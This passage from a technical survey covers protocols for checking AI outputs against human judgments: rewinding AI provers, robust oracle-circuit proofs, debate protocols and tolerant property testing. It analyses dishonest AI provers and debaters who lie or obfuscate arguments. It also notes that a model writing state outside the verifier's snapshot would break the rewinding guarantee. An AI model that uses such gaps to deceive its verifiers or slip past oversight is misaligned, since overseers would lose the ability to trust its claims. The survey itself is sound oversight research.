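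At the length Chen and colleagues suggest, these checksums would be about 80% as long as the whole list for a million questions and ε = 1%. A code that treated each question and its answer as one symbol would reduce this to about 2%.

### Commitments and costs

In a second protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover sends a cryptographic hash of the whole list, a short fingerprint that lets the prover reveal single entries later but not change them. The prover then proves that it knows a list that matches the hash and leads to the claimed output. The verifier asks for 2/ε random entries, or 200 for ε = 1%, and checks them with the oracle.

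This takes only a constant number of rounds, but it is secure only against provers that can't break the hash function. Guan and colleagues question whether AI oversight should depend on such assumptions. They cite work showing that, assuming the new AI-discovered algorithms for 3-SAT, the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm also has a subexponential algorithm. Some cryptography relies on that problem being hard. Their own protocol replaces the hash with rewinding.

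The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The circuit has ℓ oracle gates and depth D (the length of its longest path), and it queries the oracle in d rounds. Here n is the length of the input and output.

| Protocol | Oracle queries | Rounds of interaction | Verifier's running time | Cheating provers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, questions fixed by the input | 1/ε | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n | All |
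| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | d/ε | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | All |
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n | Those with limited computing power |
| Guan and colleagues, after preprocessing the circuit | 1/ε | Logarithm of the circuit's size | 1/ε + n | All that the verifier can rewind |

The first two protocols save more of the expert's time than of the verifier's. With ℓ = 1,000,000 oracle gates, ε = 1% and depth D = 100, the term εℓD is already a million steps.

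### Rewinding the model

When the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls, the verifier can save and restore the model's state. Guan and colleagues use this to keep the model from adapting its answers. The model first computes its whole proof without sending it, and the verifier saves the state. The verifier then asks for one position of the proof, restores the saved state, asks for another, and so on. Each reply depends only on the saved state and the position requested, so together the replies define a fixed proof, as if the model had written it down in advance.

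This works only if the snapshot covers everything the model can use, including its source of randomness. If the model could write to a file outside the snapshot, it might store information there about an earlier question, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The proof contains the oracle's answers and the value of every gate in the circuit, encoded with an error-correcting code. The verifier checks that the proof is close to the encoding of a consistent run with the claimed output. It then samples oracle gates, recovers their questions and answers from the encoding with the prover's help, and compares the recovered answers with the oracle's. Follow-up questions need no separate treatment, because the gate values determine them.

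For ε = 1%, one run samples 180 oracle gates and accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. Half of that bound accounts for unlucky sampling, and the rest accounts for errors in checking and decoding the proof. The verifier can restore the model to its starting state and repeat the protocol. Five runs make 900 oracle queries and reduce the probability of error to at most 0.4%.

### The digit experiment

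Guan and colleagues tested the efficiency of their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that takes only six nonzero pixels of an image as input and classifies the digit correctly for 59.4% of random selections. Each circuit queried the oracle on many selections from one image and output whether more than half of the answers were a given digit. The circuits had between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle gates.

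For each circuit, they calculated exactly how many answers would have to change to reverse an output. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. They capped the chance of accepting a false output at 2^−40, less than one in a trillion.

The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. At 2^26 gates, this was 840,000 times fewer than running the circuit would take. The number is small because ε is high. Sampling to the same standard with ε = 1% would take 2,828 queries.

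The verifier's running time grew from 0.45 to 1.9 milliseconds. Running the circuit directly was faster than verification up to about seven million gates, but took 16 milliseconds at 2^26 gates. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table. With a slow oracle, the number of queries would matter far more.

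Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They selected 50 images whose smallest circuits had ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show that typical images, let alone realistic oversight tasks, are robust. The verifier also didn't strictly need a prover, because it could have estimated the majority by querying about as many random selections itself. The protocol becomes necessary when a circuit processes the answers further or its later questions depend on earlier answers, and neither was true of these circuits. The protocol also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state.

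In a second experiment comparing rewinding with cryptography, Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast proof system for a computation without an oracle, and replaced its hashes with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. One reason is that the original Flock has to withstand an attacker who retries in private until the random challenges are favourable, while a rewindable prover gets one attempt per run and the verifier sees it.

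### When the honest prover gets some answers wrong

Every honest proof in the digit experiment passed. The oracle was a classifier that often misidentified the digit, but the prover took its answers from the same classifier, so they always agreed with the oracle's. The completeness guarantees in both papers assume this agreement. If the oracle is a human expert, an honest model would have to either get every answer from the expert, which the proof is meant to avoid, or predict the answers and get some of them wrong.

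Let η be the honest error rate, here the fraction of oracle answers that an honest prover gets wrong. The protocols in both papers reject if any check fails, so they share the problem of the strict PCP checker. With η = 0.1% and 300 checks, they would reject an honest prover 26% of the time.

If η is less than ε, the verifier could solve this by counting the failed checks and accepting if their share is below a threshold between η and ε. Robustness helps the honest prover as well as the verifier, because a list with only an η-fraction of wrong answers still leads to the true output, so the honest prover can prove that its output follows from its flawed list. A false output still requires more than an ε-fraction of wrong answers. Neither paper makes this argument, which is an inference from their proofs.

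Suppose ε = 1% and η = 0.1%. If the verifier makes 1,000 checks and accepts when at most three fail, it rejects the honest prover about 1.9% of the time and accepts a false output at most about 1% of the time. If η is 0.5% instead, the verifier needs about 6,500 checks, with up to 46 failures allowed, to keep both error rates near 1%.

A dishonest prover can still hide wrong answers below the threshold, as with any tolerant checker, but by the definition of robustness these answers can't change the output. The verifier can therefore trust the output without trusting each answer, but only as much as it trusts the oracle. A threshold doesn't protect against an expert who is systematically wrong.

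The threshold works with the protocols that use a hash or rewinding, because they check the oracle's answers separately from the rest of the computation. In Guan and colleagues' proof, the threshold changes only the part of the error that comes from sampling. Their rule for repeated runs requires every run to accept, so it would also have to change. The verifier could instead count failures over all runs.

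The same change would undermine the protocols based on proofs of proximity. In these protocols, the verifier uses the entries it reads both to check the oracle's answers and to decide whether the computation is correct. The soundness proof holds only if all of these entries match the true list. If the verifier allowed a few mismatches, a dishonest prover could wait to learn which positions the verifier will read, then alter just the entries that make the final check pass.

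Such a protocol would need a tolerant proof of proximity. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) constructs one for a simple computation, the average score of a model's outputs. For example, an auditor could check a company's claim that 3% of its chatbot's answers are harmful, even if the auditor's raters sometimes disagree with the company's. The company reports the total score of a random sample, then the totals of its two halves. The auditor picks one half at random, and they split it the same way until one answer is left. The auditor scores that answer and rejects with probability equal to the difference between its score and the company's, so disagreement between raters raises an honest company's chance of rejection by no more than the average size of that disagreement.

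Let g be the gap between the level of error in a claim that the auditor must accept and the level it must reject, and let κ be a bound on the average disagreement. Disagreement reduces the usable gap to g − 2κ. If g is 5 percentage points and κ is 1 point, the usable gap is 3 points, and the auditor has to score nearly three times as many answers as it would with no disagreement. If g is still 5 points but κ is 2.5, the guarantee no longer holds.

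Couteau and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which the prover and the verifier each see the input through random noise. If the honest prover's view is noiseless and the noise rate is known, proofs exist for every problem that small-depth circuits can solve. Otherwise, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some of these problems have no such proof.

Even with a threshold, an honest prover has to get everything except the oracle's answers exactly right. It must ask the follow-up questions that its own answers lead to, even when those answers are wrong. It must compute every AND, OR and NOT gate correctly, encode the results without error and reply consistently with that encoding. A single wrong gate value makes the recorded run invalid, and the encoding spreads the error through the proof. Ordinary software can do all this reliably once it has the answers. But if the model itself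 makes an inference between two questions, the threshold tolerates a mistake in that inference only if the circuit treats it as another oracle question.

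## Debates whose conclusions do not hinge on single claims

In the single-prover protocols, the verifier checks answers at random because a lie might be anywhere. A debate adds a second AI model that can help find the lie. Papers on debate usually call the model that defends an answer Alice and its opponent Bob. Early debate theory assumed that the judge's answers were exact. Later protocols allow for imprecise judgments but limit how much a conclusion can depend on any one of them.

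### Judgments that come with a probability

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that need little work from either the honest debater or the judge. The debates use a noisy oracle. When asked whether a study has a serious flaw, for example, it answers yes with some fixed probability, like a rater drawn at random from a panel that disagrees.

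In one example, Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each step that needs human judgment, she states a probability, such as a 75% chance that a rater would call a certain study flawed. She and the other debater, Bob, then settle the answer with a random number. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides between yes and no, so neither can control the outcome. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to the probability she stated. If Bob never stops the debate, her final answer stands.

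Errors too small to dispute can still add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent judgments all come out yes. If each is certain to come out yes, the conclusion is certain too, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a Lipschitz condition: shifting each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ must change the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ, for some number K. K is about 1,000 in this example and 1.5 for a majority vote of three independent judgments.

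Under this condition, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the probability of either error to below 1%. The number of human judgments per debate is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

The constants are large, however. The judge allows a stated probability to be off by 1/(600K), which is 0.17 percentage points for K = 1. Measuring one disputed judgment that precisely takes about 20 million samples in the published protocol. (The same authors checked a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, with different constants.)

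An honest Alice also has to predict the raters' answers to within a fraction of a percentage point at every step, because Bob can stop the debate at the step where her prediction is worst. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems, and leave open whether approximately correct provers would be enough.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check. A recursive debate avoids most of that work by having Alice split her claim into a few sub-claims. Bob picks one, Alice splits it again, and so on until they reach a sub-claim that a human can judge.

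In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest Alice to win such debates. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, so he knows that one of her sub-claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and that may be infeasible. Alice doesn't know which one is false either.

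Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. In their protocol Alice is the prover and Bob only estimates probabilities:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
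3. Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim. A random draw from his estimates gives each sub-claim an answer, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the claim.
4. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

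The stakes grow by a fixed factor from each round to the next, so the final comparison with human judgment counts most.

Suppose Alice's argument has one false sub-claim among 100 and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every Alice there is a Bob whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth on average. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists, and it uses the true answers to construct him, so in practice training would have to find him.

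### Stability and the 2026 correction

A dishonest Bob can use the same kind of estimate against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true because 100 sub-claims are all true, and a human can judge each sub-claim directly. Bob puts the probability of the claim at 0. He then estimates that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The two estimates agree, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. Bob's estimate gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, so when the human confirms the one Alice picked, she gains only 0.01. If the stakes grow fourfold per round, she would have received 1/16, or 0.0625, from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying even though Alice made no mistake.

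To prevent this, the protocol needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probability for each sub-claim lead to an error of at most ρε in the probability of the conclusion. In the example, errors of 1% in the sub-claims produce an error of 100% in the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

The stakes have to grow by a factor of at least ρ per round. Hundredfold growth would protect Alice here, but her payoff for an honest debate would shrink to 1/10,000. With d levels of sub-claims, the payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), which for fragile arguments is too small to train on. The only harm from instability is that correct arguments can lose, since an honest Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice whether or not her argument is stable.

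A correction in July 2026 closed a gap in the original definition of stability. The original definition measured errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his estimates for each sub-claim given the answers drawn for the earlier ones. It covered only a Bob who stays close to the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers, which excluded a Bob who is accurate after the likely sequences but completely wrong after the unlikely ones. For example, Bob could allow a 1% chance that all the sub-claims are false together. His overall probability for each sub-claim is then off by just 1%, and so is the probability of the conclusion, even if the conclusion is a majority vote.

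The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim under Bob's estimates. The original theorem had ρ = 1/2, so errors were supposed to halve at each level. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever a conclusion depends on its sub-claims at all, and errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

The change also affects one of the original paper's remedies, supporting each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Voting helps if Bob's errors are independent, but they can be correlated. Suppose nine pieces of evidence support each of the 100 sub-claims, and Bob estimates that for one sub-claim, chosen at random, a random five of the nine pieces are wrong. His estimates then imply that the conclusion is certainly false, although his estimate for each of the 900 pieces is off by only 1/180. Under the corrected definition,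 voting has raised ρ from 100 to 180.

### Measuring fragility with a linear program

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. The paper measures fragility by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. This sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable in the corrected sense.

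Take the answers that Alice gives to her sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program that gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B:

maximize ∑ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

If many small blocks can overturn the conclusion without overlapping much, the total is large and the argument is fragile. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t_i to each sub-claim i:

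minimize ∑ t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the weights of its sub-claims add up to at least 1.

Bob picks sub-claim i to check with probability t_i/ρ, where t_i is its dual weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. That block has a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

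In an example by Li and colleagues, a claim about statistics counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the question are correct and support it. Suppose there are 900 papers and Alice says that 600 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 450 really do, so she is lying about at least 150 of her 600. Bob picks one of the 600 at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of choosing one she lied about. The linear program gives the same probability as 1/ρ, with ρ = 4. The 600 papers split into four disjoint blocks of 150, each with weight 1, so ρ is at least 4. In the dual, a weight of 1/150 on each of the 600 papers also adds up to 4, so ρ is at most 4.

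Picking uniformly at random from all 900 papers would catch a lie only one time in six. The ε-robustness of Chen and colleagues, which Li and colleagues treat as a special case, is based on this kind of uniform check.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. If even one of the 50 doesn't, there is no majority, so each of them is a sensitive block by itself and ρ is 50. A single random check finds a lone lie with probability 1/50, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If the protocol allows a ρ of at most 4, Bob objects and Alice loses, even if her count is right.

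### How depth multiplies the cost

In the full protocol, each sub-claim that Bob picks becomes the next claim, which Alice must then split. At every level, her sub-answers must lead to the answer she is defending, and ρ must be below the limit. After d levels, a human judges the remaining question.

If Alice's original answer is false, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ at each level of moving to another false answer, so one run catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024. To catch a lie with 99% probability, the judge needs about 4,700 runs, each with one human judgment. That is far fewer than the roughly 590 trillion questions at the bottom of the complete tree if Alice splits every claim into 900 sub-claims.

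Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn human judgments only through queries. In the majority example, however a checker divides its queries among the papers, at least one of the four blocks of 150 receives no more than a quarter of them, and a liar can put all the lies in that block. Repeating this choice at every level gives a set of human judgments that overturns the original conclusion but receives at most a fraction ρ^(−d) of the queries.

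With m queries, the checker's chance of accepting therefore differs by at most m·ρ^(−d) between the true case and some false one. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the checker needs at least 1,000 queries to be right 99% of the time in both cases. The bound applies when every claim in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. The query count includes Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so the bound still applies when an honest Bob has to ask for the answers.

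The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average over many questions, and Bob has a single honest strategy that works whatever strategy Alice uses.

### Honest debaters who get some answers wrong

Li and colleagues proved that an honest Alice always wins if her argument is stable enough, but their theorem assumes that she answers every sub-claim correctly. They don't analyse what happens if she makes mistakes. The rest of this subsection is an inference from their proof.

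Suppose Alice's original answer is true, but some of her sub-answers are honest mistakes. Bob samples these the same way he samples lies. If he picks a mistake at the bottom, the human contradicts Alice and she loses. If he picks one higher up, she has to defend a false claim. If her next set of answers is correct, it will contradict that claim, and she loses immediately.

Let h be the probability that an honest Alice loses a run because of a mistake. The guarantee for lies is only that a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). To separate the two with certainty of method, whatever the liar's strategy, the judge needs

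h < ρ^(−d).

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, honest mistakes must therefore make Alice lose fewer than about 1 run in 1,000. The single-prover protocols require the honest error rate to be below ε, and the condition here is the same with ρ^(−d) in place of ε.

As with PCPs, it is better for the judge to count Alice's losses than to reject at the first one. If h is 1 in 5,000, the judge can hold 20,000 debates and accept if Alice loses at most nine. The chances of rejecting an honest Alice and of accepting a lie are then each below 1%.

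The limit on individual answers is even stricter, because each run samples one answer per level. If a fraction η of the answers at every level are wrong, regardless of how Bob weights them, h is about dη. The table shows the limits for ρ = 4.

| Depth d | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie per run | Honest error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 190 |
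| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 5,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 10 million |

Most of these honest mistakes would not change the conclusion. If Alice wrongly lists six of the 600 papers as supporting the claim, the other 594 still support it. But Bob picks one of the six in 1% of runs, which at depth 5 is ten times the rate at which he is guaranteed to find a lie. A liar can keep that rate low by concentrating wrong answers where they overturn the conclusion, while an honest Alice's mistakes are spread throughout her answers.

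### An opponent who knows where the mistakes are

So far Bob has picked sub-claims at random. In other debates he chooses which step to dispute, as in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). In that protocol Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, Bob points to one gate, and the judge checks only that gate. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. The debaters have unlimited computing power and make no mistakes. If an honest Alice got 0.1% of the gates wrong, Bob could win by pointing to any one of the thousand errors, even if her final answer was right.

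The protocol of Li and colleagues has a similar weakness because Bob does the sampling himself and nothing forces him to use the dual weights. If Alice has misjudged one of 600 papers, random sampling finds the mistake once in 600 runs, but if Bob recognizes the mistake, he can pick that paper every time.

The judge could prevent this by drawing the sub-claim at random, with the dual weights as probabilities, instead of letting Bob choose it. The guarantee would be the same, because the proof that a lie gets caught uses only those probabilities. But in most runs the judge would then miss a lie that Bob knew about and could have exposed in a single run.

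In prover-estimator debate, Alice picks the sub-claim, but Bob can steer her to one she is wrong about. Suppose she believes a false sub-claim in the last round. Bob gives exact estimates for all the other sub-claims and 90% for this one. Alice sees an error only in that estimate, so she picks this sub-claim and says the estimate is too low. The human judges the sub-claim false, and Alice loses 0.9. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, she earns 1/4,096 from an honest debate, so this loss cancels her earnings from about 3,700 honest debates.

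The guarantee for prover-estimator debate requires an Alice that could answer every sub-claim correctly on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 5, that allows such mistakes on only one question in about 410,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if this requirement is met, training that reaches the intended equilibrium produces an Alice that is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

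### Whether fragile arguments should lose

These protocols reject some correct arguments on purpose. Li and colleagues defend this for arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgments, saying that one should be very suspicious if changing a single piece of evidence would overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists already apply this standard. In a meta-analysis, researchers typically leave out each study in turn and measure how much the overall result changes.

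This defence is convincing when the judgments themselves are unreliable. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim and a reviewer misjudges one paper in a hundred, the count could easily be wrong even if everyone is honest. The defence is weaker when each step has a definite answer. A single invalid step makes a mathematical proof invalid, but this fragility is no reason to doubt the proof if someone has checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol rules out some fragile but correct arguments.

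Alice can't avoid the problem by splitting such a proof more finely. If a proof has 1,024 steps, she can claim that both halves are correct, then split one half into quarters, and so on for ten levels. Each split has ρ = 2, so the argument stays within a limit of 4 at every level. But if exactly one step is wrong, each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Catching it with 99% probability takes about 4,700 runs with one human judgment each, so it would take people less work to read all 1,024 steps.

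Barnes raised a related objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, doubting that the protocol shows much about how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are for recursive debate. The original problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. In some cases the debaters may understand the subject well enough to see quickly which branch of a large, fragile argument is wrong. A protocol that used this knowledge could accept more correct arguments.

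The lower bound of Li and colleagues implies that such protocols are possible only if they can learn about human judgments in some way other than asking for them one at a time. This is already possible for mathematical steps, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step without human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods could work for human judgment, because those methods exploit the code of a computation and nobody can read the code that produces human judgment.

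## What tolerance costs

Tolerance required little extra work in many of the earlier examples. A checker can tolerate errors in a linear function or in a smooth, strong PCP by running more of the usual tests and counting the failures. For some other properties, a checker that must accept nearly valid inputs has to read far more of the input than one that must accept only valid inputs.

### Inputs that carry their own proof

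Fischer and Fortnow (2006), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, describe an example with lists of numbers. An input of a million numbers might consist of 999 copies of a list f with 1,000 entries, followed by a list g with 1,000 entries. The input is valid if f contains every number from 1 to 1,000 exactly once and g gives each number's position in f.

An ordinary tester compares a few entries across the copies of f. It then picks a position i, reads f(i), looks that number up in g and checks that the answer is i. Suppose f contains only 500 different numbers, each appearing twice. For each number, g can give only one of the two positions, so at least half of these checks fail, and ten checks catch the problem with probability 99.9%.

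Suppose the tester has to tolerate errors in 0.1% of the input. The list g is exactly 0.1% of the input, so the tester must accept a correct f even if every entry of g is wrong. When g is useless, the tester can only look for a repeated number in f. In the example, it needs about 37 reads for an even chance of finding a repeat. The number of reads grows with the square root of f's length, while the number of checks that use g stays at ten.

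Examples like this one usually lose their effect when the numbers are written in bits. Fischer and Fortnow therefore replaced g with PCPs of proximity, the proofs that let a verifier confirm with a few reads that a string is close to valid. Their construction, first released in 2004, works as follows:

1. They start with a property that is hard to test without help. A string has this property if it consists of two even-length palindromes in a row, such as 0110 followed by 1001. For strings of m bits, any tester needs on the order of √m queries.
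2. A valid input consists of many copies of such a string, followed by proofs that the string has the property. As m grows, the proofs' share of the input shrinks towards zero.
3. An ordinary tester checks that the copies agree and runs the verifier on the first copy, which takes a constant number of queries.
4. A tolerant tester has to accept copies of a valid string even if zeros replace all the proofs, because the proofs are such a small part of the input.

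One could therefore test a single string for the palindrome property by copying it many times, adding zeros and running the tolerant tester. If the tolerant tester were fast, this test would be fast too, but no fast test for the property exists. Fischer and Fortnow conclude that a tolerant tester for inputs of length n needs at least n^c queries, for some constant c > 0. This applies to any fixed amount of tolerance. Even a tester that accepts inputs within 0.0001% of valid, and rejects only those at least 25% away, needs n^c queries once n is large enough.

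The constant c is small because the proofs are much longer than the string, and the copies must be longer still. For example, if the input has length n = m³, √m is only n^(1/6), which is ten queries for a million bits. Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications*, point out that newer, shorter proofs raise the bound to n divided by a power of log n.

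They then raised the lower bound further with a property that is as hard as possible to test but has even shorter proofs. The property is based on polynomials whose degree is half the size of the field. Any half of the values of a random such polynomial look exactly like random numbers, so a tester without a proof has to read a constant fraction of the string. The resulting lower bound for tolerant testing is n divided by a power of log log n, or of log log log n, and so on for any fixed number of logarithms. For a million bits, log log n is about 4.3. Tolerance can therefore raise the number of queries needed from a constant to nearly n.

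These properties are artificial, and someone designing a proof format can avoid the problem, as Guruswami and Rudra did for codes and Paradise did for PCPs. The lower bounds matter more when the checker has to work with a format that someone else chose.

### Monotone functions of many bits

Tolerance also appears to require many more queries for some natural properties, such as monotonicity for functions of d bits. The ordinary tester of Khot, Minzer and Safra makes about √d queries, and *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) proves that no tester can do much better, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

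Chen, De and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* that non-adaptive tolerant testers, which choose all their queries in advance, need at least about 2^(d^(1/4)) queries for some thresholds ε1 and ε2 that are a constant distance apart. The best known tolerant tester comes from agnostic learning and makes about 2^√d queries.

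The proof divides the input bits at random into control bits and action bits. The control bits select a region, and the action bits determine the function's value within it. Some of these functions are close to monotone in each region, and others are far from monotone. To tell them apart, a tester has to query two inputs in the same region whose action bits differ in many places.

The tester isn't told which bits are control bits and which are action bits, so two inputs it picks that differ in many places almost always differ in some control bits. In an earlier construction by Pallavoor and colleagues, half of the bits are action bits and each setting of the control bits is its own region. Two inputs that differ in 20 places are then in the same region with probability about one in a million. *Testable Testing* (2026) explains that most pairs of queries reveal little because they are either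 too close together or in different regions.

The earlier construction worked only for functions very close to monotone, because the action bits mattered only when exactly half of the control bits were 1s. Chen, De and colleagues instead select the regions with a random formula devised by Talagrand, so the action bits matter for a constant fraction of inputs.

The table shows how these numbers grow, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

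| Input bits d | Ordinary testing, √d | Lower bound for non-adaptive tolerant testing, 2^(d^(1/4)) | Best known tolerant tester, 2^√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,024 | 10^30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 billion | 10^301 |

The lower bound hardly matters for a table with a million entries, which describes a function of only 20 bits. The gap becomes serious for functions too large to write out in full, such as the behaviour of a program with thousands of input bits.

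Adaptivity might also reduce the number of extra queries that tolerance requires. It does for juntas, functions that depend on at most k of their input bits. Chen, De and colleagues proved that non-adaptive tolerant junta testers need about 2^√k queries for thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, while ordinary adaptive testers need about k. But *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (2026) reports an adaptive tolerant tester that makes only about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries.

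*Exponential Quantum Advantage in Testing Fourier Dimensionality* (2026) studies a related property, which a function has if its value depends only on k parities of the input bits. As k grows, the number of queries needed for tolerant testing grows about as fast as for ordinary testing, but the tolerant testers take much longer to run.

### Dense graphs and probability distributions

Fischer and Newman proved that, in the dense-graph model, every graph property that can be tested with a number of queries independent of the graph's size also has a tolerant tester whose number of queries is independent of that size. In this model, a tester asks whether pairs of vertices are joined by an edge, and a graph's distance from a property is the fraction of pairs that have to change for the graph to have it.

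Graph properties don't depend on how the vertices are labelled, so a designer can't reserve a small, fixed part of the graph for a proof. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) describes a related theorem of Goldreich and Trevisan, that any tester can be replaced by one that picks random vertices and looks only at the connections among them, using at most the square of the original number of queries. Such a tester already has some tolerance. If it picks 20 vertices, it reads 190 pairs, so when 0.1% of all pairs are wrong, it avoids all the wrong pairs at least 81% of the time.

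Fischer and Newman's result goes further and covers any two thresholds ε1 < ε2. Their algorithm relies on a theorem that the vertices of any graph can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the connections between most pairs of groups look random. The density of connections between the groups determines how often each small pattern of vertices occurs, and therefore whether the ordinary tester would accept. The algorithm finds the smallest change in these densities that would make the tester accept. If the densities have to change by 3% on average, changing about 3% of the graph's vertex pairs is enough to produce that change.

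However, the number of groups can be enormous. Gishboliner, Kushnir and Shapira (2023), in *Testing versus estimation of graph properties, revisited*, explain that the work required grows as a tower of exponents whose height is the number of vertices the ordinary tester samples. For five vertices, the tower is 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. They used a weaker kind of grouping to reduce the work to a double exponential, which for five vertices is 2^32, or about 4 billion, apart from a factor in the exponent that depends on ε. For properties that still hold when vertices are deleted, such as being colourable with three colours, they need only a single exponential. In 2026, Carenini and Seth reduced the work to a polynomial for all testable properties in this model.

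The equivalence doesn't extend to all graphs. According to Ron, Goldreich and Wigderson proved a strong separation between ordinary and tolerant testing for graphs in which each vertex has only a few connections.

For many properties of probability distributions, tolerant testing needs only a limited number of extra samples. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) studies properties that don't depend on the names of the outcomes. It proves that if ordinary testing takes Λ random samples from the unknown distribution, tolerant testing takes at most about Λ², up to logarithmic factors. An ordinary tester rarely sees the same outcome twice if its probability is well below 1/Λ², so it learns almost nothing about such outcomes. The more likely outcomes must therefore determine whether a distribution has the property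 or is far from having it, and about Λ² samples are enough to learn their probabilities.

Tolerant testing can require far more samples than ordinary testing. Testing whether n outcomes are equally likely takes about √n samples in the ordinary case and about n/log n in the tolerant case. For a million outcomes, that is about 1,000 samples compared with at least 50,000, ignoring constants.

### Promising never to reject an honest prover

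Even where tolerance otherwise adds few queries, a tester needs many more if it must never reject an input within its tolerance. *A Note on Tolerant Testing with One-Sided Error* (Tell, 2016) uses the hybrid argument described earlier to prove that such a tester must read more than ε1·n positions.

This bound applies to essentially every property, because its proof requires only one valid input and one far input. It holds even if the tester rejects far inputs with only a tiny probability. A checker that must never reject an honest prover therefore can't reduce its reads by catching fewer false proofs.

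A checker can make far fewer queries if it is allowed a very small chance of rejecting an honest prover. Suppose a tolerant tester makes ten queries and is wrong a third of the time. Running it 375 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to below one in a billion. This takes 3,750 queries, however long the proof is.

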